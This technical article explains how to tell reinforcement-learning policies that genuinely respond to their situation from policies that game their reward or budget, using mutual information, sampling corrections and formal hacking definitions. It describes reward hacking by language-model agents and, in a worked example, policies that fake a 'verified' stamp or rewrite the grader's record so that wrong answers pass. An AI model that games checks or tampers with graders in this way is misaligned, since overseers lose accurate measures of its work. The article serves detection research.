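# Telling state-dependent learning from reward or budget gaming in reinforcement learning: the diagnostics and their limits

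## The problem and a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. A scoring rule assigns a number to the result of the program's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program that scores well after training may have learned to respond appropriately to each situation, or it may have found a loophole, for example by satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task or by exploiting how the rule penalises time and effort. The final score is often the same in both cases, so tests to distinguish them have to examine something else, such as how the program's behaviour varies with the situation or how it uses its allotted time and tools.

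### Basic terms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents reinforcement learning as a framework for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information. The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. At each step, the policy receives a state and produces an action. The state is the information available to the policy at that step, such as a robot's sensor readings, the pieces on a board or, for a language model, the question and all the text so far. The action is the next thing the agent does, such as turning a joint, calling a search engine or writing the next word. The policy is usually a neural network, and it gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state until the task ends or a limit is reached.

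The formal model behind these terms is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on what happens next. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy, written J(π), is its average return over many episodes. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high J.

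Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the policy directly. The procedure runs the current policy many times, scores each attempt, and shifts the network's parameters so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less so. For language models the average usually comes from a group of attempts at the same question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

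Âᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the group),

which many implementations then divide by the spread of the group's rewards. In its simplest form the update moves the parameters θ in the direction of Σ Âᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where x is the question and yᵢ the answer. Only the number rᵢ enters this rule. How an attempt earned its reward makes no difference to the update, and a behaviour that never turns up among the sampled attempts gets no reinforcement, however good it would have been.

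### Proxy reward and true reward

The number in that update is the proxy reward, the reward that the training code actually computes. The true reward is the score the designer wanted, measured independently of the proxy. The two differ because what a designer wants is usually hard to compute. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers now train large models on mathematics and coding using automatic checkers of the outcome. If such a checker compares only final answers, it will pass a solution that reached the right answer by a lucky guess.

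*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small grid environments for studying unsafe behaviour. Each environment has a reward function and a separate performance function. Experimenters judge the agent by the performance function, which it does not observe. In the Boat Race environment, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, and the agent receives reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction.

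Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text and trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them with a policy-gradient method. In Boat Race, the models learned to step on and off one arrow tile repeatedly. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about +22 while the hidden reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have brought the hidden reward to about +50. Before training, the same models had scored near the floor with no such gap, so the gap came from training on the observed reward. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it fully converged, but the smaller models learned the same loop. The lap-completing policy never appeared among the sampled attempts, so the update could not reinforce it.

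This is reward gaming, also called reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally using pairs of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Çağatan and Zhao could measure the gap between the rewards because the hidden reward came with the environment. For most real tasks, the true reward is expensive to measure, because an expert has to read every answer, or it arrives too late to help, so tests that work without it are useful.

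### What a budget is

Writers on reinforcement learning use "budget" to mean at least three things. It can be an amount of money, the total computing power used for training, or a limit on what a policy may use within one episode, counted in steps, tool calls, or tokens (the word-fragments that language models read and write). Khatri and colleagues use the word both for a run's training compute, which reached 100,000 GPU-hours in their largest run, and for the 12,288 tokens of "thinking" that each answer may contain. From here on, "budget" means the limit within an episode.

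An agent's budget, spending and cost are different quantities. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates them in a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web. The budget is the maximum number of calls the agent may make to each tool on one question, and spending is the number it makes. The study computes cost afterwards, in cents, as the price of the tokens plus the price of the tool calls. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro made on average 14.24 searches and opened 1.36 pages per question, at a cost of 9.9 cents. We therefore can't infer much about how many calls a policy will make from a generous budget.

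In many tasks the right action depends on how much of the budget is left, so the remaining budget has to be part of the state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a two-state problem. The agent starts in state A, where staying gives no reward. Jumping to state B gives a reward of 1, but the agent can't leave B, and every further step there gives −1. Suppose an episode lasts five steps. Jumping on the last step gives a total reward of 1, while jumping on the first gives 1 and then loses 4, for a total of −3. A policy that receives the number of steps remaining can wait for four steps and jump on the fifth. If the policy receives only "A", its input is the same at every step until it jumps, so it can only jump with a fixed probability at each step. Any probability above zero gives a negative total reward on average over the five steps,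 so the best such policy never jumps.

The technical name for this defect is state aliasing: situations that call for different actions look identical to the policy. The Markov assumption fails, because the time limit bears on what happens next and the state leaves it out. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, reach the same conclusion for costs in general. In their setting an episode ends after a fixed number of steps or as soon as spending on any one resource exceeds its budget, as when a robot's battery runs flat, and they define the policy as a mapping from the state and the remaining budget to an action. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, have a further reason for making the budget an input. If the designer fixes it before training,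 nobody can change it afterwards without training again. (Their budget bounds the average cost, so a single episode may exceed it.)

For language-model agents, the change can be as small as a line of text. Liu and colleagues added a note after each tool response showing how many calls had been used and how many remained, without retraining the models. Accuracy rose for all three models on all three search benchmarks. On BrowseComp, its hardest benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6% to 14.6%, with an uncertainty of 1.2 points on each figure. The gains are modest and may not come entirely from the note, because the agents also received a short guideline on how to behave at different budget levels.

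A policy that knows the remaining budget can also exploit the point where the episode stops. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, with the remaining time in its input, and it learned to throw itself forward and fall near the end of the episode, which gains a little extra distance. The same movement may or may not be gaming, depending on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the greatest distance within the time limit, the leap is a sensible use of the last few steps. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping and set the limit only to keep training episodes short, the policy is gaming the budget, because it gains reward from how the limit is set, using a leap the task didn't require.

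### Five policies on one task

A small invented task lets us compare such cases exactly. A language model answers questions, half of them easy and half hard. Before answering, it may run checks, each of which is one tool call, with a budget of four per question. An easy question takes one check to solve and a hard question takes three. The state holds the question, whose wording reveals whether it is easy or hard, along with the results of the checks so far and the number remaining. An automatic grader passes or fails each answer. Proxy success is the share of answers that the grader passes, and true success is the share that are correct. The proxy reward for a question is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, minus a small amount c for each check.

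A question takes at most three checks and four are available, so the cap has no effect here. It would matter if the same four checks had to cover two questions. A hard first question would leave one check, which is enough for an easy second question but useless for a hard one. The right response to a hard question would then depend on how many checks were left.

The adaptive policy runs one check on easy questions and three on hard ones. The constant policy runs four checks on every question. It is an open-loop policy, meaning that its actions follow a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent observes. The shuffled policy chooses between one check and three at random, with equal probability, regardless of the question. It gets every easy question and half of the hard ones right, for 75% overall.

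The other two policies game the grader. Both run one check on easy questions. On hard questions, the first policy runs no checks and attaches a false "verified" stamp, which the grader accepts only on hard questions. The second uses three checks on hard questions to rewrite the grader's record so that any answer passes. Skalse and colleagues would class the second policy's exploit as reward tampering, the corruption of the process that produces the reward, which they treat as a special case of reward hacking. The first policy exploits an error in the grader without changing it.

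| Policy | Checks on easy / hard | Mean checks | Proxy success | True success | Proxy reward at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 / 3 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Constant | 4 / 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Shuffled | 1 or 3 / 1 or 3 | 2 | 75% | 75% | 0.65 |
| Cheap exploit | 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.975 |
| Costly exploit | 1 / 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.90 |

Training responds to the last column, where the stamp scores highest. In one example, four attempts are sampled for a hard question, with c = 0.05. An honest attempt with three checks earns 0.85, as does an attempt that uses three checks to rewrite the record. An attempt that makes one check and answers wrongly earns −0.05, and one that uses the stamp earns 1.00. The group mean is 0.6625, so the advantages are about +0.19, +0.19, −0.71 and +0.34. The update reinforces the stamp most. It reinforces honest work and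 rewriting the record equally, and further training on the same rewards will not correct that.

Developers have a practical reason to charge for each check. *LightSearcher* (2025), a system for search agents, addresses the tendency of models trained for accuracy to make too many tool calls, which in the example is a drift towards the constant policy. The simplest remedy is a flat charge for every call, like the one above. *Translate-R1* (2026), a study of language models that can call a translation tool, compares four schemes, including a flat charge, and notes that the flat charge penalizes calls equally whether or not the language needs the tool. In the example, three honest checks on a hard question earn 1 − 3c, which beats giving up only while c is below one third. Above that value, the best honest policy makes one check on easy questions and none on hard ones. It would then make exactly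 as many checks as the cheap exploit, but its proxy success would drop to 50%.

Other schemes try to penalize only wasted effort. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a method for training models on multi-step tool use, a task whose reference solution takes four calls has a budget of six, and the penalty starts with the seventh call. The two extra calls leave room for legitimate exploration, but the model can also waste them without penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) instead adjusts the pressure for efficiency to the difficulty of the question, defined as d = 1 − (share of the model's attempts that are correct). It multiplies the reward of each attempt by d + (1 − d)ε, where ε is a factor for the efficiency of that attempt. Efficiency therefore has no effect on a question the model always fails (d = 1) and its full effect on one it always answers correctly (d = 0). This suits the adaptive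 policy well, provided that the grader judges correctness accurately. With the grader of the example, the false stamp would make every hard question look mastered, so d would fall to 0 and the scheme would press for fewer checks on questions where honest work needs three.

Without the column for true success, an observer cannot tell the adaptive policy from the costly exploit. The two match in every remaining column, and they match on easy and hard questions taken separately. The observer can still distinguish the other three policies. The shuffled policy is the only one with proxy success below 100%, and the constant policy and the cheap exploit differ from the rest in their mean checks, 4 and 0.5 respectively. But an observer who does not know that hard questions take three checks could interpret the 4 as care and the 0.5 as efficiency.

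Checking whether behaviour depends on the question also fails, on its own, to identify the exploits. Both exploits do one thing on easy questions and another on hard ones, so a measure of dependence such as mutual information (how much knowing the state tells you about the action) is as high for them as for the adaptive policy. The constant policy takes the same action on every question, yet answers them all correctly. A policy can therefore respond to the state without earning the reward honestly, and vice versa.

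An observer can separate the adaptive policy from the wasteful exploit only by looking at what the checks do, or by changing something (the budget, the reasoning, or the observations) and seeing whether the two policies still behave alike. The available tests come from control engineering, adaptive sensing (the study of which measurement to take next), research on how language models reason, and work on detecting reward hacking. Researchers in each field developed their tests for their own purposes, and a test that works well for one pair of policies in the table can be useless for another.

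## What it means for behaviour to depend on the state

A policy's behaviour depends on the state if knowing the state makes its next action easier to predict. Information theory expresses this as a number, starting from entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If p(a) is the share of all decisions in which a policy takes action a, the entropy of its actions is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits, and a choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit. Natural logarithms give nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the same quantity worked out within each state and averaged over the states. The mutual information between state and action is the difference:

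I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

The mutual information between state and action is zero when a policy behaves the same way in every state, and reaches its maximum, the action entropy H(A), when the state fully determines the action.

In the question-answering example, the state is the type of question (easy or hard, equally common) and the action is the number of checks. The best honest schedule that ignores the state runs three checks on every question. It answers them all correctly and earns a proxy reward of 0.85 when each check reduces the reward by 0.05. The last two columns compare each policy with that schedule.

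| Policy | H(A), bits | H(A\|S), bits | I(S;A), bits | Proxy reward against the fixed schedule | True success against the fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.05 | same |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | same |
| Shuffled | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −25 points |
| Cheap exploit | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.125 | −50 points |
| Costly exploit | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.05 | −50 points |

The adaptive and shuffled policies have the same overall mix of actions, so they have the same H(A). They differ in H(A|S), because knowing the type of question doesn't make the shuffled policy's actions any more predictable. Neither quantity distinguishes the adaptive policy from the exploits.

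### Varying, helping, and using the right feature

Calling a policy "adaptive" can mean that its actions vary with the state, that this variation improves the result, or that the variation depends on the feature the designer had in mind. Mutual information between states and actions is evidence only for the first claim.

A policy whose actions vary with the state but serve no goal is easy to build. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* does so by picking a random action for each state of a small environment and keeping it fixed. The state then determines the action, so H(A|S) is zero and the mutual information between state and action is as high as the mix of actions allows. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) even penalises a policy during training if it needs a lot of information about the state without a proportionate gain in reward.

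To find out whether the variation helps, we have to compare the policy with the best one that ignores the state. The adaptive policy beats the fixed schedule by 0.05 because it makes one fewer check per question on average. If checks didn't reduce the reward, the gain would vanish, but the mutual information would stay at 1 bit. The result also depends on which reward we compare. Both exploits score higher than the fixed schedule on the proxy but much lower on true success. Here, we call a policy state-conditioned if its variation affects how well it does the task itself.

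It is harder to tell whether the policy uses the intended feature, because features tend to occur together. Suppose that in training every hard question is long and every easy one short. A policy that runs three checks on long questions then behaves exactly like one that runs three on hard questions. Now suppose instead that one in ten hard questions is short and one in ten easy questions is long. The policy that uses length wastes two checks on long easy questions and fails short hard ones, which make up 5% of the total. We can detect this reliance on length with conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), which *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the information X and Y share that does not depend on Z. With length held fixed, difficulty provides 0.47 bits of information about the action of the policy that uses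 difficulty, and none about the action of the policy that uses length.

Even this fails on the costly exploit, which also chooses its number of checks based on difficulty, the feature it is meant to respond to, but then uses those checks to cheat.

### Adaptive scanning

Bakker, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search*, used mutual information to measure how much a policy adapts. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, usually one column at a time, and measuring fewer columns shortens the scan. Their policy receives the image reconstructed from the measurements so far and chooses the next column to measure, until its measurement budget runs out. The reward is the improvement in structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how closely the reconstruction matches the full scan.

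Bakker and colleagues give a counterexample to treating high mutual information as proof of a good policy. Knee images in the study have 128 columns. Suppose a policy makes one measurement on each of 128 images, picks a different column for each, and always picks the same column for a given image. Its H(A) is ln 128, about 4.85 nats, and its H(A|S) is zero, so it has the highest possible mutual information, yet it is useless for scanning knees. They argue that trained policies are less prone to this problem because training rewards adaptation only where it improves the image. That argument relies on the reward, because if the reward has a loophole, training also encourages whatever variation exploits it.

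They trained policies in two ways. The greedy method credits each measurement only with the immediate improvement in the image, while the non-greedy method also credits it with later improvements. For comparison, they built a non-adaptive oracle, which at each step picks the column that helps most on average across the test images and uses it for every image. Another oracle picks the best next column separately for each image. Both oracles need the full scans, so a real scanner could use neither. The table gives the final SSIM scores.

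| Method | Knee, 16 columns added | Knee, 28 columns added | Brain, 28 columns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6948 | 0.6602 | 0.5820 |
| Non-adaptive oracle | 0.7213 | 0.7421 | 0.8909 |
| Non-greedy policy | 0.7223 | 0.7421 | 0.8886 |
| Greedy policy | 0.7230 | 0.7442 | 0.8917 |
| Per-image oracle | 0.7379 | 0.7623 | 0.8872 |

A greedy policy can beat the non-adaptive oracle only by adapting to the image, whereas a non-greedy policy could also do so by planning ahead. The greedy policy's result is therefore evidence that adapting helped, though only a little. On knee images, its gain over the non-adaptive oracle was about a tenth of the gap between the two oracles, and a single schedule used for every patient could achieve most of the improvement over random measurement.

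In the brain results, the oracle that adapted to each image by choosing the best next column to measure scored worse than the oracle that treated all images alike. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing one column at a time misses pairs that are useful only together.

Bakker and colleagues plotted the mutual information separately for each measurement, and it differed most between the trained policies when the budget was long. With 28 added columns on knees, the greedy policy's mutual information rose steeply over the first few measurements, and the non-greedy policy's never caught up. With 16 added columns, the non-greedy policy started low and overtook the greedy one about halfway through the measurements. Bakker and colleagues attribute the weak adaptation partly to noise in the training signal. At the end of training on the longer knee task, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy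 update was 2.15 for the greedy method and 0.96 for the non-greedy one. They explain that a policy trained on a noisy signal learns what works for the average image, which would make the low dependence a failure of learning rather than a result of gaming.

### Walking without reading the state

Some tasks need much less state dependence than we might expect. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim with a policy that receives no observations. Each joint i follows a sine wave,

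qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the position the joint should take and the phase θᵢ advances at one speed during half of the cycle and another during the rest. A search procedure tunes the amplitudes, offsets, phase shifts and the two speeds, about a dozen numbers in total. After that, a computer could write out every command before the episode starts.

They compared the oscillators with three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DDPG, and with ARS, a simpler random search for linear policies. These are the average scores, with the oscillators on their basic amount of training:

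| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

The open-loop policy had the best score on Swimmer and beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah. (PPO's results on Hopper and Walker are identical, including the margin of error, which may be a copying mistake.) SAC did far better than the open-loop policy on the other four tasks, so the sensors do carry useful information. Tripling the open-loop policy's training raised its scores to 2,130 on Ant and 4,003 on HalfCheetah, still less than half of SAC's. A respectable score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a policy reads its sensors, though SAC's score on HalfCheetah is well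 beyond what the open-loop policy achieved.

A fixed schedule can't adjust to unexpected events. When Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots in random directions during the episode, the oscillators performed worse, and by design they can't recover from a fall. Sensor faults didn't affect them, but SAC's performance deteriorated quickly when noise reached a single sensor. A version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor coped much better. Raffin and colleagues conclude from this that the sensor wasn't essential to the task, so ordinary SAC had made its actions depend on a reading it didn't need.

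SAC's policy walked faster than the oscillators in simulation (0.81 versus 0.55 metres per second) but slower on a real four-legged robot (0.04 versus 0.36). Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to its jerky, high-frequency commands.

Whether these robots are open-loop depends on where we draw the boundary of the policy. A low-level controller uses the joint's actual position to convert each target position into a motor torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment. If we took the torque as the action instead, the same robot's actions would depend on the state. A figure for I(S;A) therefore means little unless we know what counts as the state and the action.

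*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies when a controller should take probing actions, which provide information but carry a penalty. For a small probe, the penalty and the value of the information both grow with the square of the probe's size, so whether probing is worthwhile depends on the problem, not on the probe's size. Once a certain parameter of the problem passes a threshold, probing beats the open-loop policy by a margin that grows linearly with the length of the task.

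### When one situation dominates

A policy that ignores the state can also earn a high return when one situation is much more common than the rest. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) built a small grid world in which one of two goals gives a reward, and the agent can take a detour that reveals which one. A probing policy takes the detour and acts on what it learns, while a shortcut policy always heads for the same goal. The shortcut policy earned a high return when that goal held the reward in 90% of episodes. When Galozy reversed the odds without retraining, the shortcut policy's return dropped sharply, while the probing policy's stayed stable.

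Galozy's measure of dependence does not take into account how common each situation is. It holds the agent's current observation fixed, changes only what the agent learned earlier, and sums the absolute differences between the two resulting sets of action probabilities. The total ranges from 0 (no response) to 2 (completely different actions). In the grid world, it is 2 for the probing policy and 0 for the shortcut.

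Mutual information, by contrast, depends on how often each situation occurs. A policy that always picks the right one of two actions scores 1 bit when the two situations are equally common, 0.47 bits when they split 90 to 10, and 0.14 bits when they split 98 to 2. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of variety in the test cases and reveal little about the policy. Galozy's measure avoids this problem, but the tester has to know in advance which two situations to compare.

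Galozy also proves that mixing policies can erase dependence. In the running example, the adaptive policy and its mirror image, which runs three checks on easy questions and one on hard ones, each have 1 bit of mutual information. If we choose between them by a coin toss for every question, the result is the shuffled policy, which has none. Pooling several policies, or several stages of one training run, in one log can hide dependence in the same way.

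Further training can also erode a behaviour's dependence on the state. Galozy trained agents with memory on equally common situations, then continued training with one situation making up 98% of episodes. Return in the common situation held steady while the measured response to the situation shrank. In these experiments, this response shrank before performance under reversed odds fell. The tasks are tiny and Galozy presents them as demonstrations of a mechanism, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in large systems.

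### Schedules that follow the clock

The constant policy has zero mutual information between state and action when the action is the number of checks per question. Suppose we instead define the action at each step as either running a check or giving the answer. The policy checks at steps one to four and answers at step five, so the entropy of the action, H(A), is 0.72 bits. The state includes the number of checks remaining, which determines the action, so the mutual information is also 0.72 bits. The policy now appears to respond to its state, even though it does the same thing on every question.

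The same effect is stronger in the walking robots. Their joints follow the commands, so a robot's posture is correlated with the next command. In a log of postures and commands, the mutual information between the two would be high even though the policy never receives the posture.

Conditioning on the time step t removes the dependence that comes from timing alone. I(S;A|T) measures how much the rest of the state reduces uncertainty about the action among decisions made at the same point in the episode. It is zero, as it should be, for any policy with one fixed schedule, including the constant policy and the oscillators.

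Pardo and colleagues argued for showing the policy its remaining time, but they note that this lets it learn an open-loop schedule, which can be easier to learn than a response to the state. Such a schedule can even be optimal if every episode starts in the same place and nothing in the environment is random. Hiding the remaining time doesn't reliably stop the policy from learning a schedule, since it may be able to infer the time from other observations. One of their examples is a runner's distance from the start.

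In such an environment, the conditional measure can also be misleading. If every episode unfolds identically, the state at a given step is always the same, so I(S;A|T) is zero for any policy, even one that relies heavily on its sensors. The tester has to vary the episodes, for example by randomising starting positions, before the measure can detect dependence on the state.

The right action can depend on time alone. In the two-state problem from the previous section, the best policy waits four steps and jumps on the fifth, so its I(S;A|T) is zero even though it is optimal. In another of Pardo and colleagues' problems, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in line moves the car forward half of the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and carries a 10% risk of a crash. The right choice depends on both the distance to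 the exit and the time left, and a policy that received the remaining time learned to combine them. Two drivers at the same step but different places in the queue may need different actions, so here I(S;A|T) picks up real adaptation to the state.

### Dependence that comes from small samples

So far we have treated the probabilities as known. In practice a tester often has only a log of states and actions and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Counting makes unrelated quantities look related. If we group the states into K_S groups, there are K_A actions, and the log holds N decisions, then a policy that ignores the state will on average show a mutual information of about

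(K_S − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2N) nats.

With 100 groups, 8 actions and 1,000 decisions, the formula gives (99 × 7)/2,000, or about 0.35 nats. The maximum for 8 actions is 2.08 nats. Each group has only ten decisions for eight actions, so some actions occur three times and others never, and this unevenness looks like a preference in the counts.

The simplest correction is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate. This works well when each combination of state and action is expected to occur several times. Here the expected count is only 1.25, and the formula underestimates the bias. If all eight actions are equally likely and each group has exactly ten decisions, an exact calculation gives a bias of about 0.42 nats, so subtracting 0.35 would leave 0.07 nats of spurious dependence. With 10,000 decisions, the bias before correction drops to about 0.035 nats and the formula is accurate enough.

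A permutation test avoids the approximation. The tester shuffles the logged actions among the states, which breaks any link between them but keeps the count of each action, and then recomputes the mutual information. Repeating this 999 times shows what values a policy that ignores the state would produce on a log of this size. The average of the shuffled values estimates the bias. If none of them reaches the original value, the probability of getting such a result when actions don't depend on the state is about 1 in 1,000.

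Shuffling single decisions assumes that they are independent, which decisions within an episode rarely are. The test would be badly wrong about the oscillators, wrongly showing dependence because shuffling would break the rhythm that commands and postures share. If episodes have equal length, the tester can instead exchange whole sequences of actions between episodes. The oscillators' sequences are all the same, so exchanging them changes nothing and the test correctly shows no dependence. A policy that draws a random schedule at the start of each episode could still produce a false result, because its early actions affect the state in ways that help predict its later actions. To rule that out, the tester has to change the policy's inputs, for example by shuffling or freezing its observations.

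The counting problem is severe for language models because almost every prompt is unique. Suppose we log one attempt by the shuffled policy at each of 1,000 different questions. Each state then appears with only one action, so the estimated H(A|S) is zero and the estimated mutual information is a full 1 bit, although the true value is zero. Sampling each question 16 times, as many training runs already do, would reduce the error to about 0.03 nats for a policy that chooses between two actions. Sorting the questions into easy and hard would also work, but grouping can hide dependence on anything the groups ignore, such as topic. *RAGEN-2* measures mutual information between prompts and the reasoning text that follows them, where the number of possible actions is far larger.

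A tester with access to the policy's probabilities can avoid most of this. Bakker and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over the test images and compared the entropy of that average with the average of the entropies for individual images. The difference is exactly zero for a policy that gives the same probabilities for every image, whatever the sample size. For continuous quantities, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* uses an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes mutual information as difficult to estimate and trains a neural network to approximate it. Both methods remove the need to choose groups, but they require other choices that affect the answer.

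### A robot arm measured during training

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the mutual information between states and actions, I(S;A), as a simulated robot arm learned to reach a target over 200,000 steps. They estimated it from counts of binned states and actions. I(S;A) rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits while the average episode shortened from about 450 steps to about 4. They found the same pattern in all four training runs and reported one in detail.

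The paper describes no correction for small samples, and its first estimate came from 5,000 steps. The state entropy of 3.39 bits in that estimate implies at least 11 occupied state bins, and the action entropy was close to the maximum for 343 action bins. The formula then gives a bias of about 0.5 bits, so more than half of the initial 0.84 bits may be spurious. Later estimates used all the steps so far, and by 200,000 steps the bias would be a small fraction of a bit. Because the bias inflates early estimates more than later ones, it makes the reported rise look smaller, so the rise looks real. However, the final estimate of 2.83 bits pools decisions from every stage of training, so it doesn't describe the finished policy.

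Reid and colleagues also propose the measure as an alarm for faults, and the bias is a serious problem for that use. They froze the trained policy, added noise to its sensors, and recomputed the figures over windows of 2,000 steps. The abstract describes "pronounced drops in state-action coupling", but the drop they report in I(S;A) is 0.058 bits. Other quantities fell much further, including a loss of 1.83 bits between one state and the next. Before the noise, a window held about 27 distinct states and 150 distinct actions, for which the formula gives roughly 1.4 bits of spurious information. Afterwards the number of distinct actions fell to about 61, which lowers the formula's value to between 0.6 and 0.8 bits. These are rough figures, because there were only 2,000 decisions for some 4,000 combinations, but the expected change in the bias is about ten times the change they measured. We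 therefore can't tell from a shift of 0.058 bits whether the link between state and action weakened, strengthened or stayed the same.

Reid and colleagues rewarded the arm for progress on its intended task and did not include a policy that exploits its reward. In their runs, I(S;A) rose alongside real learning. In the running example, it would also rise, from 0 to 1 bit, if a policy moved from random guessing to the costly exploit.

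## What counts as gaming the reward or the budget

A definition of gaming has to rest on something other than dependence on the state. Skalse and colleagues base theirs on how two rewards rank the same policies. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

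Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by the proxy (1 to 0) but loses by the true reward (1 to 2), so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic instead of the kitchen raises the proxy and leaves the true reward at 1, but a tie doesn't count as a reversal.

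Unhackable pairs like this one depend on the robot having only eight plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reasoning is simplest for policies that can choose between other policies at random at the start of an episode and follow the chosen one to the end. Suppose both rewards agree on the best policy and the worst, and let the 70% mixture be the policy that follows the best one in 70% of episodes and the worst one in the rest. Under each reward, any other policy is worth as much as some mixture of this kind. If a policy matches the 70% mixture under the proxy and the 40% mixture under the true reward, then the 55% mixture scores below it on the proxy and above it on the true reward, which is a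 reversal. To avoid reversals, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards.

Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, but that doesn't tell us whether a particular policy exploits it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a model trained on mathematics with a reward that includes a bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. The obvious way to exploit this bonus is padding. The model averaged about six lines, and its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a larger share of lines containing arithmetic (63% against 51%). The audit rules out only the crudest padding. It is also weak evidence that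 the model wouldn't exploit the bonus given more to gain, because the bonus stops at three lines and about nine in ten answers had at least that many.

### Waste, incompetence and the choice of baseline

The definition is more useful for testing a change from one policy to another. In the question-answering example, suppose the designer wants correct answers but also wants to limit checks, so the true reward is the share of correct answers minus the same 0.05 per check.

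| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cheap exploit | 0.975 | 0.475 |
| Costly exploit | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The constant policy is wasteful and the shuffled policy performs poorly, but neither is gaming. Proxy reward equals true reward for all three honest policies, so the constant and shuffled policies each lose as much proxy reward as true reward relative to the adaptive policy, and switching among the three cannot produce a reversal.

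Replacing the adaptive policy with the cheap exploit strictly increases the proxy, as the definition requires. The costly exploit is harder to classify because it only ties with the adaptive policy on the proxy. Compared with the constant policy, however, it raises the proxy from 0.80 to 0.90 and halves the true reward. Whether a policy counts as gaming can therefore depend on which policy we compare it with.

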